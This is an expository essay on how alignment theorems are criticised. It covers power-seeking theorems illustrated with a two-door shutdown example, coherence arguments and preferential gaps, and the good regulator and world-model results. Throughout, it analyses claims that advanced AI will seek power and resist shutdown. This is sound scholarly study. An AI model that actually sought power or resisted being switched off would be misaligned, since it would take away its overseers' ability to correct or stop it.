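# How formal results in AI alignment are criticised: assumptions, translations and counterexamples

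## What a formal result in alignment consists of, and where it can be challenged

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Some researchers have put the field's central claims into mathematics. They have produced theorems to the effect that most goals give a machine reason to seek power, and that a well-designed machine will let a person switch it off. A *formal result* here means a theorem about a mathematical model, offered as support for a claim about real or future AI systems.

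A valid proof about a model does not settle a claim about machines. Someone can accept the proof and still think that the model leaves out something important, or that one of its definitions doesn't capture the intended concept. Separating a result into its parts shows where such objections apply.

### The five parts

A formal result starts from an informal claim. For example, Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, because these aims help with a wide range of final goals. Nobody can prove or refute this claim as it stands, because "intelligent agent" and "goal" have no fixed mathematical meaning.

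The next part is a *translation*, the choice of mathematical definitions to stand for the informal concepts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) translates Bostrom's thesis into Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function assigns each state a number, the reward the agent collects there. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more total reward. The total usually depends on a discount rate between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. Here a highly intelligent agent becomes an optimal policy, a goal becomes a reward function, and the power of a state becomes, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could collect from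 there onward, averaged over many reward functions.

Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. They also assume that the futures open after one action contain a copy of the futures open after the other, so that a relabelling of the states matches every future in the smaller set with one in the larger set. Under these assumptions, and some conditions that keep the two sets of futures apart, they prove that the action with the larger set is optimal for most reward functions.

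The last part is the *bridging premise*, the unproved claim that the theorem's conclusions about its model also hold for real systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in most real tasks see only part of their situation and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but say they expect the key conclusions to generalise anyway. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and it needs a different kind of argument from the theorem.

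### Two doors

A very small case has all five parts. A machine stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to outcome x, and the right door leads to a room where the machine can choose between outcomes y and z. For example, x could be the machine being switched off, y the machine making tea, and z the machine making coffee.

The informal claim is that most goals favour keeping options open. To translate it into formal terms, let a goal be an assignment of values to the three outcomes, and let the door with more options be the one from which the machine can reach more outcomes. To define "most", take three values, say 3, 2 and 0, and assign them to the outcomes in all six possible ways. A statement holds for most goals if it holds for more than half of these assignments. Turner and colleagues define "most" in the same way. They take a reward function, form all its permutations (the same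 reward values, reassigned to different states), and count how many of them the statement holds for.

| Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Better door if the machine chooses between y and z | Better door if a coin decides between y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | left (3 against 2) | left (3 against 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | left (3 against 2) | left (3 against 1) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | right (3 against 2) | left (2 against 1.5) |
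| 2 | 0 | 3 | right (3 against 2) | left (2 against 1.5) |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | right (3 against 0) | right (2.5 against 0) |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | right (3 against 0) | right (2.5 against 0) |

We can set the coin aside for now. When the machine itself chooses, it takes the better of y and z, so the right door loses only if x is the highest of the three. That happens in two of the six assignments, and the right door wins in the other four. These counts are the same for any three different numbers, because only their order matters.

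One can prove this without counting. In every assignment where the left door is better, x has the highest value. Swapping the values of x and y gives y the highest value, which makes the right door better. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so the right door is better in at least as many assignments as the left. It is better in strictly more, because the swap never produces the two assignments in which z has the highest value. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems in the same way on a larger scale, using a permutation of the states to pair every reward function that counts against the option-rich action with another that counts for it.

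The bridging premise would be roughly that the goals real machines end up with resemble a random draw from the six assignments, and that they act on those goals well enough to pick the better door.

### Challenging the assumptions

Designers choose values deliberately, so if they want a machine that stays off when told to, they will try to give x the top value. Suppose they succeed nine times in ten. Then the left door is better at least nine times in ten, even though four of the six assignments favour the right door. The proof doesn't use probabilities; they come in only when somebody reads "most assignments" as "probably". Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their definition gives every permutation equal weight, although designers may be more likely to write down some than others, and add in their discussion that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A defender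 of the bridging premise can answer that designers often fail. That may be so, but the argument is then about which failures are likely, which can't be settled by counting permutations.

Other assumptions are made within the proof. In the two-door case, the machine needs an extra step to reach y or z, because it must enter the room before choosing between them. Suppose the machine is impatient, so that a reward one step later counts for half. The best thing behind the right door is then worth at most 1.5, and the left door is better whenever x is worth 2 or 3. That is four of the six cases, so the majority now favours the left door instead of the right. The swap argument therefore works only if the machine is patient enough. Such a condition is an *unmotivated assumption* if no reason is given to think that it holds in the cases of interest.

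Turner and colleagues prove some results that hold at every discount rate, but these require symmetries in the environment that the researchers describe as hard to satisfy. Their broader theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, for which rewards gained or lost along the way do not matter. A critic can fairly ask how closely trained systems resemble such agents.

### Challenging the translation

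Tea and coffee are both hot drinks, so we could describe the right-hand room as leading to one outcome, "a hot drink". There are then only two outcomes to assign values to, and each door is better in half of the assignments, so there is no majority. If we instead split y into tea with milk and tea without, four outcomes with four different values give 24 assignments. The right door is better in 18 of them, which is three quarters instead of two thirds. With n outcomes in the right-hand room, the share is n out of n + 1, which approaches 1 as we split the outcomes further. The theorem is correct in each case, but the size of the majority depends on how finely we describe the drinks, even though the machine and the doors stay the same.

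Some descriptions may be better than others, but the reason for preferring one has to come from outside the theorem, and it should not be that the description gives the larger majority.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of step *explication*, the replacement of a somewhat unclear concept by a new and more exact one. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he held that a replacement should be exact, similar to the old concept in its intended uses, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other demands allow. All four are matters of degree, and Carnap allowed trade-offs between them. For example, biologists departed from ordinary usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, but the change improved biology. On this account, a vague concept has no single correct replacement, and several can exist side by side for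 different purposes.

Explicating a word sometimes shows that it covers two concepts. Carnap's example was "confirmed", which can mean that evidence makes a hypothesis probable, above some threshold, or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a handful of plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that some of those principles are about the first concept and some are about the second, and that the absurd conclusion no longer follows once they are separated.

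By Carnap's criteria, counting reachable outcomes is exact, simple and fruitful, in that it allows a theorem. It is weak on similarity to the ordinary concept, because a person does not ordinarily gain options when somebody else makes a longer list of the drinks. Turner and colleagues tried to keep their definition of power close to the ordinary sense. They began with the plain average of the best total reward available from a state. That average credits the agent with the reward in the state it already occupies, which it cannot control, and it tends to grow without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, so they corrected it for both. With all six assignments weighted equally, the corrected measure gives the right-hand room a power of 2⅔ and outcome x a power of 1⅔, which matches the intuitive ranking. But merging tea and coffee makes the two sides equal on this measure too, so it still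 depends on how the drinks are listed.

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears when restated exactly was never a real one. That reply is of limited use in alignment, because whether a machine will resist being switched off is a question about what will happen, and a definition that makes the question awkward to ask does not remove it. A critic who thinks that a theorem about "power" leaves out the kind of power people worry about is making Strawson's objection, and an answer has to show that the definition still covers that kind of power.

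### Challenging the claim with a counterexample

In a variant of the example with three outcomes and a patient machine, a fair coin, rather than the machine, decides between y and z in the right-hand room. The right door now leads to a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of the values it gives to outcomes, so it values the right door at the average of its values for y and z. In the last column of the table, four of the six assignments favour the left door, although the machine can still end up in more places by going right. This variant is therefore a *counterexample* to the claim that most goals favour the door that reaches more outcomes. A counterexample is a case that meets a claim's stated conditions and in which the claim is false.

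In the coin version, the result depends on the specific values, which it did not when the machine chose for itself. With the values 3, 1 and 0, the coin version again gives four in six for the right door, because an average of 1.5 is greater than 1. The claim still fails, because it was about every set of values.

The natural repair is to require that the agent itself can choose between the outcomes. This is an *added restriction*, a condition written into a theorem to exclude a known counterexample. Turner and colleagues' theorem already has a condition that excludes the coin. A fifty-fifty mixture of y and z is not a copy of the certainty of x under any relabelling, so the theorem does not apply. They remark that irregular randomness in an environment can make the condition hard to satisfy. The coin refutes the looser claim that a reader might take from the theorem. Their measure of power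 also gives a sensible result here, since the room with the coin scores 1⅔, no more than x does.

### Lakatos on proofs and their exceptions

Mathematicians have long responded to counterexamples in this way. The classic study is an essay by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which his editors published as a book, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), after his death. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents the history of a single conjecture as a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils. Euler conjectured that for every polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof removes one face, stretches the rest flat like a rubber sheet, divides it into triangles, and removes the triangles one by one, which is supposed to leave the sum unchanged at every step.

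A pupil notices that taking a triangle out of the middle removes a face and nothing else, so the sum does change. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof (a lemma) but not the conjecture, and the cube still gives 2. The two-door proof would have one as well if it claimed that swapping the values of x and y always reverses which door is better. When z has the top value, the right door is better both before and after the swap. The theorem would still hold, because the proof only needs the swap to reverse which door is better on assignments that favour the left.

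A *global* counterexample refutes the conjecture. Euler's conjecture says that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, but the sum is 4 for a solid cube with a cubical hollow inside and 0 for a picture frame. These two shapes also refute the lemma that any polyhedron can be stretched flat after losing a face. The coin likewise refutes both a conjecture and a lemma. With 3 on x, 2 on y and 0 on z, the left door is better both before and after the swap.

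A counterexample can also refute a conclusion without contradicting any written step of the proof. Gregory Currie explains in his discussion of Lakatos that the proof must then rest on a hidden lemma, which somebody has to find and state. The impatient machine would be a counterexample of this kind to a version of the two-door theorem that did not mention waiting.

In Lakatos's dialogue, one pupil responds to the hollow cube by declaring that it is not a polyhedron, and he produces a new definition for each new exception. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and another pupil complains that it turns a daring guess into a mere convention. A defender of the two-door claim does the same if he responds to the coin by announcing that "reaching an outcome" always meant being able to select it. His definition may be better, but he has changed the claim and is presenting the new version as what everybody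 had meant all along.

Another response to a counterexample, discussed in *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, is to assert the formula only for convex polyhedra, where it is safe. Lakatos calls this exception-barring, and the teacher in his dialogue objects that it ignores the proof and may exclude many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. In the doors example, the corresponding move would be to ban chance altogether, which is more than the proof needs. If the left door leads to a coin toss between two outcomes, and the right door offers a choice between two such tosses, each over its own pair of outcomes, then every option involves chance and the swapping argument still works.

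The teacher prefers to find the exact step that failed and write it into the theorem as a condition, which Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation. The formula then holds for "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Turner and colleagues add the same kind of condition when they require one set of futures to contain a copy of the other, because the swap depends on exactly that. In Lakatos's classroom, however, the first condition is not enough. A small cube standing on a larger one is simple but gives 3, because one of its faces is a ring, so the teacher has to add a condition on faces as well.

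Each condition of this kind makes the theorem less open to counterexamples but also narrower, and anyone applying the theorem outside mathematics has to show that the condition holds. Once the two-door result is limited to machines that choose for themselves, for example, anyone citing it about a real system has to show that the system will make the choice.

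## Checking what a cited theorem says: coherence and the good regulator

Critics can sometimes challenge a formal result without new mathematics, by comparing the wording of a cited theorem with the claim it is supposed to support. They have done this for two ideas that AI safety researchers often cite: that a competent agent must maximise expected utility, and that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

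### The coherence argument

Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis and end up where they started. Arbital's online explainer *Coherence theorems* uses this example, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, to introduce the idea that an agent must be choosing dominated strategies if its behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ordering of preferences. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

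The argument about AI has three steps:

1. There are theorems ("coherence theorems") to the effect that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

"Represented" means that some assignment of utilities fits the agent's preferences, whether or not the agent calculates anything. People who use the argument usually add that such agents are likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

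The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the first step is false. He checked the theorems people cite for it and found that none contains that claim.

### What the cited theorems prove

The most famous is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

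- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z with the same probabilities, whatever Z is.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

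The theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or dominated strategies. An agent that breaks an axiom can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent is ever worse off for breaking it.

Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form but different axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derives them from the agent's preferences. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is another result of this kind, and neither it nor Savage's theorem involves dominated strategies.

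Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly one dollar. In general, a bookmaker can guarantee such a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and a companion result covers agents that revise their beliefs in the wrong way. Both results constrain only what the agent believes, not what it wants, so they can't show that its preferences satisfy the four axioms. The same goes for Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from axioms about degrees of belief.

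The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. Suppose an agent has to choose a policy before it knows whether the day will be wet or dry. We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with its utility on a wet day on one axis and its utility on a dry day on the other. If the agent may also randomise between policies, and no other policy dominates the chosen one, we can draw a straight line through the chosen policy's point with every available policy on or below it. The slope of that line gives probabilities for wet and dry, and the chosen policy maximises expected utility under those probabilities.

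This theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. But plotting the points requires a single utility number for each outcome, which already requires complete and transitive preferences. Thornley points out that without completeness there are no such numbers, and therefore no line or probabilities.

One might try to establish the axioms separately, by showing that an agent that breaks them will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences, even if it knows in advance which trades are coming. Such a series is called a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money pump for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on his argument for completeness. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson wants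 to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI has to predict what advanced systems will do, which takes different premises.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can seem to need no separate assumption, because an agent that has to choose between X and Y will choose something, which suggests that it either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

Thornley answers that there are two ways to have no preference. One is indifference, which any small improvement to either option ends. The other, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, survives at least some such improvements. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first as soon as we add a dollar to it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after we add a dollar to the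 egg, in which case they have a preferential gap.

So a forced choice doesn't show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has a gap in their preferences, because someone with a gap will also pick arbitrarily. To tell which, we would have to offer the choice again with a dollar added to one option.

### The money pump, and a way out of it

The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus). It has a gap between each of these and the album (B).

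An agent starts with A, an egg, and someone offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between A and B, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A-minus, the egg minus a dollar, in exchange for B. It has no preference between those either, so it may accept again. It now has the egg minus a dollar, although it could have kept both the egg and the dollar, and it knew from the start what the offers would be.

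Complete preferences would have protected the agent. If it were indifferent between A and B and preferred A to A-minus, it would have to prefer B to A-minus, so it would refuse the second swap.

But the agent with gaps can also refuse the second swap, because its preferences permit the swap without requiring it. Thornley proposes that such an agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it won't accept A-minus. He argues that this policy makes the agent immune to every money pump for completeness. He also argues that the agent never has to act against its preferences to follow the policy if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account.

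The proof is short. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything the agent could get by turning down A was therefore worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would have kept A, so the situation never arises.

The policy had to be narrowed after publication. Suppose an agent turns down ten dollars in favour of a coin toss that pays a hundred dollars or nothing, and loses. Someone then offers it nine dollars. The policy as first written absurdly forbids the agent to take the money, because nine dollars is worse than the ten it turned down. After a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley agreed to limit the policy to situations in which the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime. The added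 restriction is modest here, because the agent still avoids dominated strategies. Losing a bet that was worth taking is bad luck.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences leave it no way to avoid the loss. It relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. An agent that refuses A-minus because it remembers the egg it gave up violates this principle. Whether that is irrational is debatable, but the argument about AI requires showing that advanced systems will in fact ignore what they have already turned down. It's hard to see why they would if remembering it protects them.

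The assumption that the agent knows the trades in advance is more doubtful. In the comments, Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that it is reasonable for predicting what advanced systems will do, and that without it there may be reason after all to expect their preferences to be transitive. He also mentioned considerations on the other side, which he credited to a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales. Dropping the assumption gives less reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent with complete preferences can also end up with a dominated outcome when it doesn't know which trades are coming. It might give up A expecting something better, then find that only worse options are available.

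### Are the theorems irrelevant?

Several commenters thought the title was wrong. One, habryka, objected that the theorems are real and obviously relevant to whether an agent is coherent, even if their assumptions do not always hold. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could say there are no voting impossibility theorems because real elections sometimes escape the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. He also doubted that the people Thornley quotes believed every advanced system must maximise expected utility. Thornley replied that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent which can't be represented as a maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in some situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this in every situation by following the right policy.

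Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's main proponents, tried to supply the missing theorem. He argued that if you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, he can charge you a penny for each swap around the circle. If you can't compare two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him complete such a circle, and he claimed you would have no reason to object. He wrote that adding the complete class theorem gives you a coherence theorem. But an agent that can't compare two goods may well object to swapping them if it sees where the swaps lead, and Thornley's policy specifies when it should. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated, and the example of the egg and the album seems to be one.

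Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's side with what I think is a better objection, that an agent that sticks to its past choices will come to look, from outside, as though it had complete preferences. Thornley agrees that once the agent has chosen A over B, it has to act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B, but says it can still lack a preference between A and a slightly better version of B. With a wide enough variety of past choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

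Thornley is right that none of the theorems he lists supports the first step of the argument as people usually word it. His critics are right that the gap is one missing assumption, and that short statements of theorems in English often leave assumptions out. But the argument depends heavily on this assumption, and nobody in the exchange gives a strong reason to expect that advanced systems will have complete preferences. Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, although by Thornley's account he takes a somewhat different view of money pumps. The point has practical interest too, since Thornley has since proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

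### Does maximising expected utility rule anything out?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah granted for the sake of argument that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, but objected that this implies nothing about how they will behave.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If every history of the world in which the creature twitches exactly as it in fact does has utility 1, and every other history has utility 0, then the creature maximises expected utility perfectly. The same construction works for any behaviour. Likewise, an airline hasn't pumped money out of a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because the customer may have wanted a few days in Paris. So if maximising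 expected utility is compatible with every behaviour, it can't be what makes a system dangerous.

Shah's claim that any behaviour fits some utility function seems to conflict with Thornley's claim that some agents fit none, but the two claims take preferences to be about different things. In reply to a commenter who held that only outward behaviour matters, Thornley described an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if its preferences are about flavours, but it may be getting just what it wants if they are about sequences of swaps. The coherence theorems don't specify which of these the agent cares about, so whoever translates them into an argument about the agent must specify it before the argument can predict anything.

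John Wentworth and David Lorell make the choice explicitly in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their model is a deterministic MDP in which the agent is rewarded only for the final state. Suppose a machine can move between any two of three rooms at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it could go to the hall, so if the policy is optimal, ending in the kitchen must be at least as good as ending in the hall. When it starts in the hall, it could go to the kitchen, so the reverse must also hold. The same reasoning applies to the third room. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms have the same value, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

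Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy has this defect exactly when its choices conflict in this way, directly or through a chain, across all the final states. So a goal about a distant outcome rules out some behaviour, even without trades or adversaries. They agree with Shah that if we can also give rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial set of rewards. They also think the result extends to nearly optimal policies, where conflicting choices would show that two final states are close in value rather than equal.

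This answers the triviality objection for agents with distant goals, but it doesn't help with completeness. If a policy sometimes picks the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an optimal agent must value them equally. An agent with a preferential gap between them would make the same choices, though, without valuing them equally. Wentworth and Lorell's policies also depend only on the time and the current state, so an agent can remember what it turned down only if the state records it. If the final state records it too, "the album, after turning down the egg" becomes a different outcome from "the album", and the two can have different values. Whether Thornley's agent counts as incoherent can therefore depend on how we describe the final states, much as the majority for the right-hand door depended on how we listed the drinks.

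Wentworth and Lorell note that the proof in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* breaks down if the agent is unsure which state it is in. A commenter asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have goals of this restricted kind. The theorem doesn't address this question, because it assumes such goals.

Grace gives a different reply to Shah. She argues that his objection is about what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. An assistant program might buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the program wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has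 a reason to change. Its designers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor would beat it. Grace expects such changes to lead to a more consistent version of the original wants, such as caring about money and memberships at a steady rate of exchange. She thinks they would rarely produce a creature that just wants to twitch.

She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that it may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

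One of Grace's examples shows where she and Thornley would disagree. A creature has no preference about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a price of about twelve. But a lack of preference that persists when the price changes by several balls is a preferential gap. Such a creature could lose out by buying a red ball for fifteen blue ones and selling it for ten, and Thornley's policy forbids the sale. If the creature can easily remember past offers, it has little reason to settle on a single price. Grace's prediction looks better if remembering is hard or the creature can't tell what offers are coming. Which of these applies depends on the particular system, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are.

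### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. People have cited the title as proof that a competent agent must contain a model of its world.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more modest account of what Conant and Ashby proved. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible (minimises their entropy) must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. This is because randomising between two responses never makes the outcome more predictable than the better of the two would. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, in which the response to each state stands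 for that state.

But a constant policy is also deterministic. Suppose a machine has to keep a windowless room equally bright in all weather, and does so by leaving the lamp on. The brightness never varies, so the machine is a perfect regulator. Its policy gives the same response to sun, rain and snow, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The proof is valid, and the theorem is true if we read "model" the way Conant and Ashby do. But a model in their sense may contain no information about what it models, which is not what people have in mind when they cite the title.

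Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator observes some data about the system and has to store what it needs in memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Suppose our machine reads a barometer in the morning and learns only later whether it must light the room, dry the laundry or water the garden. It can no longer just leave the lamp on and remember nothing. If the possible tasks are varied enough, its memory has to keep all the information the data contain about the state of the system. That is much closer to the ordinary idea of a model, and it follows from the variety of tasks, which the 1970 theorem did not have.

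### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they prove a different result. Their environment is an MDP without a reward function, with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Goals are instructions such as "reach this state, then take that action", and a goal can also offer alternative sequences, any one of which satisfies it. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a deterministic policy for each goal, and for every goal up to depth n, that policy's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

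From the policy alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0), a transition with a probability of one half and goals up to depth 51, this comes to 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require goals of depth 5,001. For a transition with a probability of 1% and an agent that is perfect up to depth 51, the error might be about 2%, twice the probability itself. As Richens and colleagues note, agents with limited competence need not have learned about rare events.

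The proof treats the agent's choices between goals as bets. Suppose a lever works 35% of the time. We give the agent a choice of two goals: press the red button first and then have the lever work at most k times in 20 pulls, or press the blue button first and then have it work more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result, so it presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the lever works about 7 times in 20, or 35%, without the agent reporting anything. No agent could place all these bets well without its behaviour reflecting how often the lever works.

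Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent must achieve every goal immediately after its first action, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. They also distinguish their result from theorems like Savage's. One can fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, but doing so tells us nothing about what the agent has learned. Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

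The conditions deserve the same scrutiny as those of the older theorems. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other excludes irreversible events, such as a machine being destroyed, which safety researchers care a great deal about. The competence condition is also strong, because an agent that can place every one of these bets nearly optimally must already know the odds in some sense. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of the goals, and they tested what happens when the condition fails by training agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell at about the rate the theorem would give as the agents became able to handle deeper goals on average.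 This is encouraging, although the environment was very small.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the other conditions. His version covers agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, and its behaviour would reveal nothing. He also shows that the result holds for deterministic agents that are competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

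Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, which is what "contain" means in their title. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Citing the paper by Richens and colleagues as proof that a capable system simulates the future before acting would repeat the mistake that people made with Conant and Ashby's title.

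Cifuentes's other extension shows how far this sense of "contain" can be from the ordinary one. He proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look identical to it. He calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After the first move, acting at random is optimal, and the agent only has to choose the right bet. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer, because acting at random would then no longer be optimal.

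## Examining assumptions: the power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues describe their theorems accurately, and the critics discussed here accept the proofs but object to what the theorems assume about agents, goals and shutdown. Comparing the descriptions with the theorems therefore won't settle much. To assess the objections, we need to know the model in more detail than the two-door example required.

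### An environment with a shutdown state

The main example in the paper has eight states. From the starting state the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never come back. If it shuts down, it stays in the shutdown state forever. Going left takes it to the entrance of a room with two further states, an upper and a lower one. It can move between these two and can stay in the lower one indefinitely, but it can't spend two steps in a row in the upper one. Going right takes it to the entrance of a similar room, where it can stay in either state.

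To compare these options, Turner and colleagues count a policy's visits to each state, giving later visits less weight. With a discount rate of γ, an immediate visit counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on. The list of totals, one for each state, is the policy's *discounted visit distribution*. If γ is 0.9, an agent that shuts down at once has totals of 1 for the starting state and 9 for the shutdown state, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … adds up to 9. An agent that goes right and then stays in the upper state has 1 for the start, 0.9 for the entrance and 8.1 for the upper state. Multiplying each state's total by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's total discounted reward.

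"Having more options" now means having more visit distributions to choose from. An agent with a fixed policy can produce one distribution by shutting down, four by going left and six by going right.

The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent starting in s can get, and E is the average over reward functions, weighted by some probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) makes the correction described earlier for the reward the agent already has, and the factor in front makes the one for totals that grow without limit.

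Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. Either state in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. The lower state of the left room has a power between these two, 7/12 for a very patient agent, because even when the upper state is better, the agent can spend only every other step there.

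These numbers depend on the probability distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state has the most power. So Turner and colleagues look for statements that hold under most permutations of any starting distribution.

### The theorems

One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if we can swap some pairs of states so that every distribution in the smaller set becomes one in the larger set. In the example, we swap the left entrance with the right entrance, the lower left state with the lower right, and the upper left with the upper right. Each of the four distributions on the left then becomes one of the six on the right. The other two are those in which the agent ends up staying in the upper right state.

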